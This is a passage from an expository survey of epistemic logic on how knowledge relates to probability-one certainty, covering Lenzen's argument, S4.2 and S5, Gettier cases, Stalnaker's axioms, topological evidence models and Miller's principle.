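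Put into English, her state sounds close to incoherent: "It is definitely heads or tails, and I definitely don't know that it is." It resembles G. E. Moore's famous sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which may well be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. But as we saw, her state is consistent in the technical vocabulary. How much this oddness matters depends on how much of the everyday meaning of "know" we want K to have.

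### Weakening S5

Axiom 5 causes the problem, so one remedy is to give it up, as Lenzen did, and as Philippe Lamarre and Yoav Shoham did in 1994. Halpern notes that they also had independent reasons for moving away from S5. Fred, the father in the first section who refuses to believe that his son takes drugs, illustrates one. If his son does take them, Fred does not know that his son is drug-free. Axiom 5 implies that Fred knows that he does not know this, but he is plainly unaware of it.

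The logics that people have proposed instead mostly lie between S4.2 and S4.4, two extensions of S4. Each adds an axiom about the formula ¬K¬Kφ, which means that, for all the agent knows, she knows φ. The S4.2 axiom says that if this formula is true, she knows that she does not know ¬φ. The stronger S4.4 axiom says that if the formula and φ are both true, she knows φ. Robert Stalnaker's system of knowledge and belief takes the same approach, with S4.2 as its logic of knowledge.

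A modified coin model shows how this works. The probabilities stay the same, and all three worlds are accessible from the edge world e, but only h and t are accessible from h and t. The relation is still reflexive and transitive, so T and 4 hold. It is not Euclidean, since h and e are both accessible from e but e is not accessible from h. The agent now knows "heads or tails" at h and t but not at e. Since h and t together have probability one, she is certain that she knows it, and positive certainty holds. The entailment axiom holds too. When the coin is on its edge, she is wrongly certain both that it is not and that she knows it is not. Lenzen's argument fails at step 3 in this case, because she does not know that she fails to know "heads or tails".

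In this model, the agent knows φ exactly when φ is true and she is certain of it. This is the S4.4 view of knowledge, which few philosophers would accept because a stubborn person may be certain on bad grounds and happen to be right. S4.2 does not imply this equivalence.

Another objection is that the modified model changes what the accessibility relation represents. In the original model, a world was accessible if the agent's information did not exclude it. She has the same information whether the coin shows heads or is on its edge, because she has not looked, yet in the modified model she can exclude the edge in one case and not in the other. If accessibility represents information, S5 is hard to avoid. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, describe the standard definition for multi-agent systems, in which two situations are indistinguishable to an agent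 if her local state, which encodes all her information, is the same in both. Being the same is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so the relation partitions the situations.

Weakening S5 therefore requires another account of knowledge. Lamarre and Shoham define knowledge as belief that remains stable as the agent takes in correct facts. If the coin shows heads, no true report would make her give up her belief in "heads or tails", but if it is on its edge, a true report of that would. So whether she knows depends on how the coin landed as well as on what she has learned. This is a respectable view of knowledge, but it differs from the notion Fagin and Halpern started with.

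Weakening S5 also separates knowledge from certainty only slightly if the agent has the same probabilities at every world. In that case, entailment makes the whole support accessible from each world in it, and positive certainty makes nothing else accessible from there. So the agent knows exactly what she is certain of at every world with positive probability, and knowledge and certainty can differ only at worlds with probability zero. Anyone who keeps both axioms in such a model has to say that when the coin shows heads, the agent knows it did not land on its edge.

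### Dropping positive certainty

Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann (1988) kept S5 and entailment but not positive certainty. Their models have two accessibility relations, one for knowledge and one for belief. Two axioms link knowledge and belief. The agent believes whatever she knows, and whenever she believes something, she knows that she believes it. With Cert in place of belief, both axioms hold in any of Fagin and Halpern's models that meets the conditions of consistency and state-determined probability.

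The Kraus–Lehmann logic does not require numerical probabilities. Friedman and Halpern replace them with plausibility measures, whose values need only be partially ordered, so two events may be incomparable. They define belief in φ as knowledge that φ is more plausible than its negation. They require that an agent who believes two propositions also believes their conjunction, that worlds she knows to be impossible have no plausibility, and that she does not regard every event as completely implausible. The result is exactly the Kraus–Lehmann logic, with S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

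Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham (1993) proposed a reading of belief that helps to explain why positive certainty might fail. On one version of their account, to believe φ is to know that φ follows from some fixed assumption α. For the coin, let α be "the coin is not on its edge". The agent knows that if the coin is not on its edge, it shows heads or tails, so she believes "heads or tails". Positive certainty would then require her to know that if the coin is not on its edge, she *knows* that it shows heads or tails. She need not know this, because the assumption can be true without her having the information that it is. On this reading, the agent's strange-sounding state is that of somebody who knowingly relies on an assumption.

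Friedman and Halpern welcome this result because they want agents to be able to recognise that their beliefs are defeasible. Frans Voorbraak had in mind a stronger notion of belief, on which a believer cannot distinguish what she believes from what she knows.

On the betting interpretation, neither description fits the agent with the coin perfectly. She would stake anything on "heads or tails", which people do not usually do with an assumption they regard as open to revision. But she would stake just as much on the claim that she does not know it, which Voorbraak's believer would never do.

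Halpern is most sympathetic to this option, for reasons he describes as pragmatic rather than philosophical. It makes situations relatively easy to model. The modeller works out which worlds the agent's information leaves open, decides which of those together have probability one, and uses these two sets to determine what the agent knows and what she is certain of.

### Restricting the entailment axiom

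Halpern's main proposal in his 1996 paper is that the entailment axiom, which people usually regard as the least controversial premise in Lenzen's argument, could be the source of the problem. A claim is objective if it mentions neither knowledge nor certainty, like "the coin shows heads". Step 4 applies the axiom to "she does not know p", which is not objective. Lenzen had defended the axiom at length, but according to Halpern, all of Lenzen's arguments concern objective claims.

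The obvious reply is that knowledge is justified true belief, perhaps with something added, so knowledge entails belief by definition. Halpern answers that the support for this definition also comes from objective claims. It is far from clear what would justify someone's belief that she does not know p, or whether such beliefs are automatically justified. His point weakens the case for the unrestricted axiom but gives no reason to think it false. For probability-one certainty, another argument supports the axiom without relying on justification. If every world with positive probability is accessible, then whatever is true at all accessible worlds has probability one, whether or not it mentions knowledge.

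To restrict the axiom, Halpern therefore has to change the truth clause for certainty. His single-agent models consist of a set W of worlds compatible with the agent's information and a non-empty subset W′ to which she gives probability one. She knows φ if φ is true throughout W. Under the usual clause, she is certain of φ if φ is true throughout W′. Under the new one, she is certain of φ if φ is true throughout W′ *when we evaluate it as though W′ were the whole set of worlds*. The two clauses can differ only when a K occurs inside a Cert. The idea is that the agent takes her certainties to be knowledge, and so reasons as if there were no null worlds.

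Halpern's example has two worlds: w, where p is false, and w′, where p is true. W contains both worlds, and W′ contains only w′. At w, the agent is certain of p, although p is false there. She does not know p, because W contains w, and so she knows that she does not know it. To check whether she is certain that she knows p, we discard w. Since p is true in the only remaining world, she knows p there. So she is certain that she knows p, and she is not certain that she does not. Step 4 of Lenzen's argument is therefore invalid, even though positive certainty, S5 for knowledge and KD45 for certainty all hold.

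Halpern gives a sound and complete set of axioms for this logic, including entailment for objective claims, positive certainty, and negative certainty, ¬Cert φ → Cert ¬Kφ. Entailment also holds for claims that are only about what the agent is certain of. Nested operators again reduce to simple ones. For example, "she is certain that she knows φ" is equivalent to "she is certain of φ", and "she is certain that she does not know φ" is equivalent to "she is not certain of φ".

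With the new clause, however, Cert no longer means probability one for every claim. In the two-world example, "she knows p" and any contradiction are both true at no world, so they correspond to the same event, the empty set. Yet she is certain of the first and not of the second. No probability function allows this, because each one gives an event a single number. The new clause describes what she would know if the only possible worlds were those compatible with her certainties. That is reasonable to model, but it isn't the probability of the event that she knows p.

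Voorbraak also restricts entailment, but in the opposite way, since his logics keep it for claims about belief and give it up for objective claims. His "objective knowledge" is close to the information reading of K, and an agent's information may settle a question without her having formed any belief about it. Halpern shows that his own models yield one of Voorbraak's logics if W′ need not be a subset of W. An agent could then be certain that it is raining even though her information rules it out.

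The three remedies give different results for the coin on its edge. In each case, the agent is certain of "heads or tails", which is false, and does not know it:

| Remedy | Does she know that she does not know it? | Is she certain that she knows it? | Is she certain that she does not know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken S5 | no | yes | no |
| Drop positive certainty | yes | no | yes |
| Restrict entailment | yes | yes | no |

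The last row is the hardest to explain, because she knows that she does not know it and is also certain that she does know it. This makes sense only if K describes what her information settles, regardless of what she would say. The first row fits the ordinary case of someone who is sincerely mistaken, and the middle row fits someone who has deliberately set aside a possibility.

Halpern does not favor any one option, because he thinks that "knowledge" and "belief" each have several legitimate meanings and that the model should suit the application. But only dropping positive certainty preserves our original definitions, on which K is truth at every world the agent's information leaves open and Cert is probability one. Weakening S5 changes which worlds count as open, and restricting entailment changes the clause for Cert. Under the original definitions, an agent who gives some open possibility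 probability zero will be certain of things that she recognizes she does not know.

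## Can knowledge be defined from certainty?

When the coin is on its edge, the agent is certain of "heads or tails" and wrong. The simplest way to define knowledge from certainty is to exclude such cases by requiring truth as well:

> The agent knows φ if and only if φ is true and she is certain of φ.

Suppose we define knowledge as true certainty, so that an agent knows φ when φ is true and she is certain of φ. She then knows "heads or tails" at h and t but not at e, as in the modified coin model of the last section. Axiom T holds by definition. Axiom 4 holds because an agent who is certain of φ is also certain that she is certain of it. If she knows φ, she is therefore certain of the true claim "φ is true and I am certain of φ", so she knows that she knows φ.

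Axiom 5 fails at e because she does not know "heads or tails" but is certain that she does. Lenzen, in *Epistemologische Betrachtungen zu [S4, S5]* (1979), gives the example of Columbus, who was convinced on reaching the West Indies that he was in India. He did not know that he was in India, because he wasn't, but given his conviction we can hardly expect him to have known that he did not know it.

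Axiom 5 fails only in cases of error like these. Suppose φ is true but the agent lacks true certainty of it. Then she is not certain of φ, and since certainty obeys axiom 5, she is certain that she is not. She is therefore certain, correctly, that she lacks true certainty of φ. With knowledge defined as true certainty, this means that if φ is true and she does not know it, she knows that she does not know it, which is a form of the S4.4 axiom. Lenzen proved that if certainty obeys KD45, the logic of true certainty is exactly S4.4. He also showed that certainty can be recovered from knowledge so defined, since the agent is certain of φ exactly when she does not know that she does not know φ.

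### Certain, right and lucky

Lenzen nevertheless rejected the definition. Suppose a man is certain that he will win Saturday's lottery because a fortune-teller told him so, and he does win. He was certain and right, but we would not say that he knew, because a fortune-teller's word is not a good reason to expect a win.

The natural repair is to require a good reason for the belief, but Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that this is not enough. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, retells one of Gettier's two cases. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has owned one for as long as Smith has known him. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones no longer owns a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and justified, but he does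 not seem to know it.

To test the definition, we can make Smith certain about the Ford and let him give Barcelona a probability of 1/10:

| Jones owns a Ford | Brown is in Barcelona | Smith's probability for this world | "Ford or Barcelona" | Does Smith know "Ford or Barcelona"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 | true | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 | true | yes |
| no | yes | 0 | true | no |
| no | no | 0 | false | no |

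Gettier's case is the third row. In both the first and third rows, "Ford or Barcelona" is true and has probability one for Smith, and he has the same evidence and justification for it. So no definition of knowledge based only on a claim's truth and its probability for the agent can give the right answer in both rows, even if it also includes the agent's justification.

One reply is that Smith should not have been certain about the Ford. If he gives it a probability of 0.99, he is not certain of "Ford or Barcelona", so the definition gives the correct result that he lacks knowledge in the third row. But by the same definition he also lacks knowledge in the first two rows, and people lack knowledge of almost everything they learn from ordinary evidence. Lenzen reports that the philosopher Franz von Kutschera instead took the failure of justified true belief as an argument for defining knowledge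 as true belief alone. On that definition, Smith and the man with the lottery ticket both have knowledge.

Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, try to exclude luck without mentioning justification. By their definition, someone who is right about φ is lucky if the logic allows her to be certain of φ when φ is false. Nobody is lucky to be right about a tautology, or about whether she is certain of something. If no claim leaves room for luck, certainty obeys T, and KD45 becomes S5. But this standard is too strict to identify Gettier cases, because it makes Smith lucky even when Jones does own the Ford, since Smith could have been certain that Jones owned it when Jones did not.

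### The case for S4.2

Having ruled out S4.4, Lenzen looked for weaker principles that nobody would dispute. He kept S4 for knowledge, KD45 for certainty and the entailment axiom, and added two more:

- Someone who is certain of φ is not certain that she does not know φ.
- Someone who is certain of φ knows that she is certain of it.

Together these yield S4.2. They also imply that an agent is certain of φ exactly when she does not know that she does not know φ, but they do not make knowledge the same as true certainty. The next candidate, S4.3.2, requires the further principle that if an agent is certain of a true claim of the form "if she knows φ, she knows ψ", then she knows that claim. Lenzen found this principle ad hoc and settled on S4.2 as the logic of knowledge.

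The original coin model violates the first of Lenzen's principles, so his argument fails for anyone who takes K to describe what the agent's information rules out.

S4.2 can represent Smith's situation. In one model, only the two Ford worlds are accessible to Smith if Jones owns a Ford, and all four worlds are accessible if he doesn't. In the third row, the fourth world is then accessible, and "Ford or Barcelona" is false there, so Smith does not know it. The model also matches the table in the other rows. Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018), in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, use a three-world model to make the same logical point, that true belief need not be knowledge in S4.2. But we chose the accessible worlds in Smith's model to fit a verdict we had already reached. S4.2 allows for lucky certainties but does not determine which certainties are lucky.

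### Three ways to define knowledge

Halpern and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "defining knowledge from belief." Their logic of belief is KD45, which we can read as the logic of certainty. They link knowledge and belief with the entailment axiom and the axiom that whoever is certain of φ knows that she is certain.

- Knowledge is *explicitly* definable if the logic proves a formula "Kφ if and only if δ", where δ does not mention knowledge.
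- It is *implicitly* definable if the agent's certainties fix her knowledge. Two models with the same worlds, basic facts and certainties must then agree on what she knows.
- It is *reducible* to certainty if we can add a definition of K to the logic of certainty and derive all the axioms for knowledge, without thereby proving anything new about certainty.

In first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", implicit and explicit definability coincide by a theorem of Evert Beth's. For operators like K they do not. Explicit definability is equivalent to implicit definability and reducibility together, and Halpern and colleagues show that knowledge never has both:

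| Logic of knowledge | Implicitly definable? | Reducible? | Explicitly definable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | yes | no | no |
| S4.4 or weaker | no | yes, as true certainty | no |

S5 knowledge is implicitly definable because two worlds are in the same cell of the agent's partition exactly when they have the same support. Worlds in the same cell must have the same support because the agent knows what she is certain of. Conversely, worlds with the same support must be in the same cell, because entailment places the support inside the cell of each, and cells that overlap are identical. In the coin model, all three worlds have the support {h, t}, so they form a single cell. Anyone who accepts S5 and the two linking axioms therefore has to let the agent consider the edge possible.

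No formula can express this definition, however. Halpern and colleagues prove this with a model of three worlds, which we can illustrate with a coin under a cup. In world a, the agent has looked and seen heads. In b and c, she has not looked but is certain that the coin shows heads. The coin shows heads in b and tails in c. At a she is certain that a is the actual world, and at b and c she is certain that it is b. Her information is the same at b and c, so they form one cell, and a forms another. She knows "heads" at a but not at b.

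Suppose "heads" is the only basic claim in the model. It is true at both a and b, and at each of them she is certain that she is in that world. Every formula built from "heads" and Cert therefore has the same truth value at a as at b. Whether she knows "heads" differs between a and b, so none of these formulas is equivalent to "she knows heads". Their truth values depend only on the actual world and the worlds in the support, but her knowledge at b also depends on c, which is a null world.

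Adding a justification operator does not make S5 knowledge reducible if the operator's own axioms are drawn from S5 and no axiom connects it to certainty. Defining S5 knowledge as justified true certainty would therefore require some account of how justification and certainty interact.

Halpern and colleagues take the second row of the table as evidence against S4.4 and all weaker logics, including S4.2. They argue that if true certainty satisfies every axiom, the axioms miss whatever distinguishes knowledge from a lucky certainty. This is a fair criticism of anyone who hopes to learn from the axioms what knowledge is. But it doesn't show that S4.2 is mistaken about knowledge, since the laws of knowledge can also hold for other notions. The failure of implicit definability supports this, because it means that these logics do not force knowledge to be true certainty.

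### Defining certainty from knowledge

Halpern and colleagues also asked whether we can define certainty from knowledge. In S5 with their linking axioms, we cannot, even implicitly. Someone who has not looked at the coin may give probability zero to the coin being on its edge, to tails, or to neither. Her knowledge is the same in all three cases, but her certainties differ.

Robert Stalnaker's axioms do fix certainty. In Stalnaker (2006), *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, he analyses a strong form of belief, subjective certainty, which from the inside feels just like knowledge. We can therefore write it as Cert. Knowledge obeys S4, and five axioms connect the two:

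| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Cert φ → ¬Cert ¬φ | She is not certain of both a claim and its negation |
| Kφ → Cert φ | She is certain of what she knows (entailment) |
| Cert φ → Cert Kφ | If she is certain of φ, she is certain that she knows it (positive certainty) |
| Cert φ → K Cert φ | If she is certain of φ, she knows that she is certain |
| ¬Cert φ → K¬Cert φ | If she is not certain of φ, she knows that she is not |

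These principles imply that Cert φ is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ. For the left-to-right direction, suppose an agent is certain of φ. By positive certainty, she is certain that she knows φ, so by consistency she is not certain that she does not know it. By entailment, she does not know that she does not know it.

For the other direction, suppose she is not certain of φ. By the last axiom, she knows that she is not. She also knows that if she knows φ, she is certain of it, because the entailment axiom is part of the logic and she knows everything the logic proves. Hence she knows that she does not know φ. So if she does not know that she does not know φ, she is certain of φ.

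We can now replace every Cert with ¬K¬K. The consistency axiom becomes ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, the characteristic axiom of S4.2. Stalnaker assumed only S4 for knowledge, and requiring certainties to be consistent strengthens it to S4.2. The axioms also imply that certainty obeys KD45.

This definition would not work in S5, where certainty would again be equivalent to knowledge, and it does not fit the original coin model, where positive certainty fails. In Stalnaker's system, anyone who is certain of something without knowing it is wrongly certain that she knows it. *A General Theory of Propositional Modal Bundled Modalities* (2026) treats "certain but does not know" as a single operator over S4.2 models, and notes that it is equivalent there to "Dunning–Kruger ignorance", or believing that one knows when one does not.

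### Evidence in hand and evidence out there

*The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2013) interprets Stalnaker's system in terms of evidence. Its models use a topology, a family of sets of worlds called open sets. The family includes the empty set and the set of all worlds, and it contains the overlap of any two members and the union of any number of them. Each open set stands for something the agent could observe. She knows φ at w if some open set contains w and lies inside φ, so that a true piece of evidence entails φ. She is certain of φ at w if every open set that contains w overlaps some open set inside φ, so that no true evidence rules out her knowing φ.

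Suppose a detector beeps if the coin is lying flat, but may take any length of time to do so. A beep proves the coin is flat, but silence never proves it is on its edge. The open sets are the empty set, {h, t} and {h, t, e}. At h and t, the set {h, t} is true evidence for "heads or tails", so the agent knows it. At e, the only open set containing the actual world is {h, t, e}, which is not a subset of "heads or tails", so she does not know it. She is still certain of it, because {h, t, e} overlaps {h, t}.

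If the detector had one tone for heads and another for tails, {h} and {t} would be open too. The only open set containing e would overlap both, so at e the agent would be certain of both heads and tails. To avoid such contradictions, the topology must be extremally disconnected. This means that if we take any open set and add every world whose surrounding open sets all overlap the original set, the result is also open. Adding e to {h} gives {h, e}, which is not open, so the two-tone detector does not meet this condition.

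Baltag and colleagues prove that a topology satisfies all of Stalnaker's axioms exactly when it is extremally disconnected. They also prove that any other semantics for the axioms amounts to one of these topologies, if it gives the same meaning to sentences that are true at the same worlds. Knowledge in these models is true belief that no further true evidence would defeat. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) extends Stalnaker's axioms from single agents to groups in a decidable logic, meaning a mechanical procedure can settle whether any formula is a theorem.

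The detector also raises a problem, because when the coin shows heads, the agent "knows" that it shows heads or tails before she has heard any beep. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, argue that Stalnaker's axioms are jointly plausible only if we switch between two meanings of "know". The entailment axiom is plausible for evidence the agent already has, since she should be certain of whatever it entails, but not for evidence that merely exists, since she may be unaware of it. Positive certainty is plausible only for evidence that exists, whether or not she has it. She can be certain of φ without being certain that the evidence she already has guarantees it, but she should at least think that such evidence exists.

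Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore use two operators. The first, K, obeys S5, and Kφ means that the evidence in hand entails φ. The second obeys S4 and expresses that φ is knowable, meaning that some true evidence entails φ. Positive certainty becomes the principle that anyone certain of φ is certain that φ is knowable. Certainty still obeys KD45.

This describes the original coin agent well. Before any beep, she is still certain of "heads or tails" and knows that she does not know it, but she is now also certain that it is knowable. Her state sounds less odd if she can add that the detector would tell her.

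Bjorndahl and Özgün need two more principles to define certainty from knowledge and knowability. The first, confident belief, is that for any φ, the agent is certain that either φ is knowable or she could find out that φ is not knowable. The second, weak factivity, is that she is never certain of anything that available evidence could refute. Given both principles, she is certain of φ exactly when she knows that no true evidence could rule out φ's being knowable.

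Weak factivity has a serious drawback because it rules out many ordinary mistakes. If the agent could look at the coin and see that it was on its edge, she could not be certain of "heads or tails". Columbus's mistake is another example, since a later voyage could have corrected it. Bjorndahl and Özgün also study logics without the two extra principles. In these, the agent is certain of whatever is true throughout a chosen set of worlds, all of which her current evidence leaves open. We can no longer define certainty from the other two notions, and the chosen set has to be a separate part of the model, as the support is in a probability model.

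### Giving up positive introspection

Stalnaker accepted axiom 4 for knowledge only provisionally. The derivation of Cert φ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ above does not use the axiom, and Klein, Roy and Gratzl show that if we drop it from Stalnaker's system, certainty still obeys exactly KD45, so we can still read it as probability one.

The result is different if we drop axiom 4 from S4.2 and keep ¬K¬Kφ as the definition of belief, without Stalnaker's other axioms. The two systems were equivalent when axiom 4 held, but now they come apart. We write B for the belief so defined, because it is no longer certainty. Take four worlds, where p is false only at w3 and q is false only at w2:

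| World | Accessible worlds | What the agent knows there |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1, w2, w3 | neither p nor q |
| w2 | w2, w4 | p but not q |
| w3 | w3, w4 | q but not p |
| w4 | w4 | both p and q |

At w1, the agent believes p because she considers w2 possible, and at w2 she knows p. She also believes q because she considers w3 possible, and at w3 she knows q. But she knows "p and q" only at w4, which is not accessible from w1, so she does not believe the conjunction. This can't happen with probability one, because if two claims each have probability one, so does their conjunction.

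Klein and colleagues use an example about hiring to rule out reading belief as probability above some threshold short of one. That reading does let an agent believe two claims without believing their conjunction. But suppose a company will hire exactly two of its n candidates. The logic allows an agent to believe, of each candidate, that she will be hired. The agent's probabilities for these n claims must add up to two, so at least one of them is no greater than 2/n. With a hundred candidates, the agent believes a claim to which she gives a probability of 0.02 or less.

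Some constraints on belief still hold here. The agent never believes a Moore sentence of the form "p, but I don't believe that p", and Klein and colleagues need an infinite series of increasingly strong conditions of this kind to axiomatize the logic completely. None of these conditions restores the link with probability. Without axiom 4, "not knowing that one does not know" is a good definition of certainty only if we also assume Stalnaker's axioms linking certainty to knowledge.

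## Can an agent be unsure of what she is certain of, or of what she knows?

An agent who violates axiom 4 can know something without knowing that she knows it. In a model with probabilities, we can also ask how probable it is that she knows it, or that she is certain of it. The woman who judged a water tank by eye was certain that the tank was not full, but gave only probability 1/2 to being certain of it. Her state is odd, and philosophers have often used a principle named after David Miller to explain what is wrong with it.

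### Deferring to a probability

Miller's principle is the rule that, on the supposition that the probability of φ is a, one's own probability for φ should be a. It involves two probability functions, which may belong to different people:

> pr₁(φ | pr₂(φ) = a) = a

The bar means "conditional on". A listener who trusts a weather forecaster completely obeys the principle. If she thinks it equally likely that he gives rain 0.9 and that he gives it 0.2, her own probability for rain is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.55. Halpern uses an interval I in place of the single number a, so that if we suppose pr₂(φ) to lie in I, pr₁(φ) must lie in I too. With I running from a to b, he avoids dividing by zero by writing:

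> a · pr₁(pr₂(φ) ∈ I) ≤ pr₁(φ ∧ pr₂(φ) ∈ I) ≤ b · pr₁(pr₂(φ) ∈ I)

Samet (1999), in *Bayesianism without learning*, recalls that Miller put the principle forward in 1966 as a paradox, and that Karl Popper welcomed it as fatal to the idea of an inductive logic. The paradox comes from replacing the number a with pr₂(¬φ), so that the supposition becomes pr₂(φ) = pr₂(¬φ), which is true only where both are 1/2. The principle would then seem to imply that pr₂(¬φ) is 1/2 whatever φ is. The substitution is invalid because a has to be one fixed number, and pr₂(¬φ) can take different values at different worlds. The paradox disappears in a model where "the probability of φ is a" is an event like any other.

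Philosophers have interpreted the two functions differently. David Lewis took pr₁ to be a person's degrees of belief and pr₂ to be objective chance. Bas van Fraassen, who called the principle Reflection, took them to be one person's present and future probabilities. Gaifman took pr₁ to be an agent's probabilities and pr₂ to be those of an expert, which the agent may not know.

Gaifman worked with a stronger version, in which the agent supposes several facts about the expert's probabilities at once. Samet, who found similar results independently, proves that this version is equivalent to two conditions. The agent must be certain that the expert is certain of his own probabilities, and her probability for each event must be the average of the probabilities he might give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Halpern, in his 1989 account of Gaifman's theorem, mentions only the first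 condition, which is not enough, because a forecaster may be certain that he gives rain 0.7 while a listener who knows this still gives it 0.1.

Supposing only one fact at a time is not enough to make the expert certain of his own mind. Imagine three worlds arranged in a circle. At each, the expert gives probability 1/2 to that world and 1/2 to the next one clockwise, and the agent gives 1/3 to each. If she supposes that the expert gives the first world 1/2, the actual world must be the first or the third, so she gives the first world 1/2 as well. The same happens with every other event. Yet at no world is the expert certain of his own probabilities. If she supposes that he gives 1/2 to the first world *and* 1/2 to the second, only the first world is left. She then gives it probability one, and the stronger principle fails. (Samet has a similar example, but its expert gives nothing to the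 actual world and 1/2 to each of the others, and then even the one-fact version fails.)

Samet reads the functions as a person's earlier and later probabilities. Economists usually assume that the later ones come from learning some fact for certain, but people often change their minds without being able to name one, for instance about a stranger's honesty after a short conversation. Samet makes no assumption about learning and requires only that if a person supposes she will later give two events particular probabilities, she should now, on that supposition, give them those same probabilities. It follows that she expects to be certain of her later probabilities, whatever made her adopt them.

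### A juror who is sure that she is sure

The two functions can also be the same. Brian Skyrms suggested this reading for an agent who may not know her own probabilities, and Halpern adopted it in 1989. Halpern claimed that the principle then holds in exactly the uniform models, in which the agent gives positive probability only to worlds where she has the same probabilities she actually has.

Half of the claim is right, because uniform models satisfy the principle. In such a model, all the worlds to which the agent gives positive probability agree on the probability of φ. If that probability lies in I, the supposition that it does has probability one, so conditioning on it leaves the probability of φ unchanged. If it lies outside I, the supposition has probability zero and the principle doesn't apply.

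The other half fails in a model with three worlds. Suppose a juror thinks she has made up her mind about a defendant but cannot say which way. At t he is guilty and she is certain that he is. At u he is innocent and she is certain of that. The actual world is s, where she gives probability 1/2 to t and 1/2 to u.

| Actual world | Probability of s / t / u | Probability of "guilty" | Is she certain of "guilty"? | Probability that she is certain of it |
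|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 |
| t | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| u | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | no | 0 |

At t and u the principle holds trivially, because she is certain of the world she is in. At s, if we condition on her probability for "guilty" being one, only t is left, where he is guilty, so the conditional probability of "guilty" is one. If we condition on its being zero, only u is left, where he is innocent, so the conditional probability is zero. Her probability is 1/2 only at s, which has probability zero, so the principle holds trivially for that value. The other events work in the same way, so Miller's principle holds throughout. But the model is not uniform, since at s she gives positive probability to t, where her probabilities are different.

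Axiom 5 fails at s, because she is not certain that the defendant is guilty but gives only probability 1/2 to not being certain of it. Axiom 4 still holds. Halpern had concluded from his theorem that KD45 is the complete logic of certainty for models satisfying Miller's principle, and that conclusion also fails. KD45 is still the logic for uniform models. Frisch and Haddawy's choice of D4, which has no axiom 5, looks better than it did in 1989, though D4 isn't the complete logic of Miller's principle either, for a reason given below.

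A footnote in Halpern's report came close to the juror counterexample. It concerns the claim that if φ has a probability above a, the agent is certain that it does. This is valid in uniform models, but Halpern noted that Miller's principle and the ordinary laws of probability do not suffice to prove it, and he attributed the gap to models whose probabilities take non-standard values. The juror example shows that standard values are enough. At s, "guilty" has a probability above 1/4, but the juror gives only probability 1/2 to its having a probability above 1/4.

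Samet wrote in a 1998 draft that Halpern had "deduced wrongly" that the principle implies introspection. Halpern's 1999 errata cite that work. According to the version Samet published in 2000, the errata correct the claim and describe the finite models in which the principle holds.

### What Miller's principle does imply

If an agent's probability for φ is p but she is not certain that it is p, she must give some chance to its being another number. Samet holds that for p to be her real probability, it should be the average of the values she thinks possible. The juror meets this condition, since 1/2 is the average of one and zero. The woman with the tank fails it when the tank is empty. She then gives "not full" probability one, but she thinks it equally likely that the tank is empty or half full. If it were half full, she would give "not full" 2/3, and the average of one and 2/3 is 5/6, not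 one.

In 1997 Samet proved for finite models that averaging is equivalent to Miller's principle. He also described the models in which both hold, treating the probabilities as rules for a random walk. From world w, the walker steps to world v with probability pr_w(v). Averaging means that the walker is as likely to be at any given world after two steps as after one. Further steps therefore do not change the probabilities, so any world that the walker eventually leaves for good must already have probability zero after one step. The other worlds fall into groups that the walker never leaves, and within a group the probabilities after many steps do not depend on where the walk began. So every world in a group has the same probability function.

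Samet calls the resulting structure an almost-partition. The worlds divide into groups E₁, E₂ and so on, plus a possibly empty remainder E₀. Within each group the agent has the same probabilities at every world and is certain that she is in that group. At a world in E₀, her probabilities are a weighted average of those she has in the groups. For the juror, the groups are {t} and {u}, and E₀ is {s}.

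Every world, including those in E₀, gives E₀ probability zero. An agent who satisfies the principle is therefore certain that she is certain of her own probabilities, but at a world in E₀ she is mistaken. D4 does not capture the fact that, at every world of such a model, the agent is certain of each instance of axiom 5, including any that is false there.

It also follows that if the agent always gives the actual world positive probability, E₀ is empty and the model is uniform. With this extra condition, Halpern's original theorem is correct for finite models.

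In 2000, Samet extended the equivalence to infinite models and added a version about estimates. Suppose John estimates his neighbour's age at 75 and we ask him to estimate his own estimate. Under the rule, he should again answer 75, even if he is unsure what his estimate is. This rule is equivalent to averaging and to a version of Miller's principle, and each of the three makes the agent certain that she is introspective.

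The converse fails. Suppose that at worlds v and w an agent gives probability 1/2 to being at v and 1/2 to being at w, and that at a third world she is certain that she is at v. She is introspective at v and w, and at every world she is certain that she is at v or w, so she is always certain that she is introspective. But at the third world she is certain that her probability for v is 1/2, when it is 1.

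Skyrms proposed a weaker constraint that rules out this last case. If an agent is certain that her probability for φ lies in some interval, then it must lie there. Anyone who gives the actual world positive probability meets this constraint, including the woman with the tank. Frisch and Haddawy think the constraint is reasonable for an agent who does not know her own beliefs, but they accept Miller's principle only if her beliefs change through learning. This division seems right to me. The woman with the tank errs in not knowing exactly what her own judgment is, and that does not obviously make her irrational.

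### Sentences about their own certainty

In all the models so far, we build a formula up from simpler ones, so no formula can mention itself. In a language that lets sentences talk about themselves, even positive introspection for certainty leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves this from very weak axioms, using a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ does not have probability one":

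1. By the equivalence, if λ is certain, then λ is false. The agent is certain of this, since the logic proves it.
2. So if she is certain that λ is certain, she is certain that λ is false.
3. Suppose she is certain of λ. By positive introspection she is certain that she is, and by step 2 she is also certain that λ is false. She can't be certain of both, so she is not certain of λ.
4. But "she is not certain of λ" is equivalent to λ, so we have proved λ. Whatever the logic proves is certain, so she is certain of λ after all.

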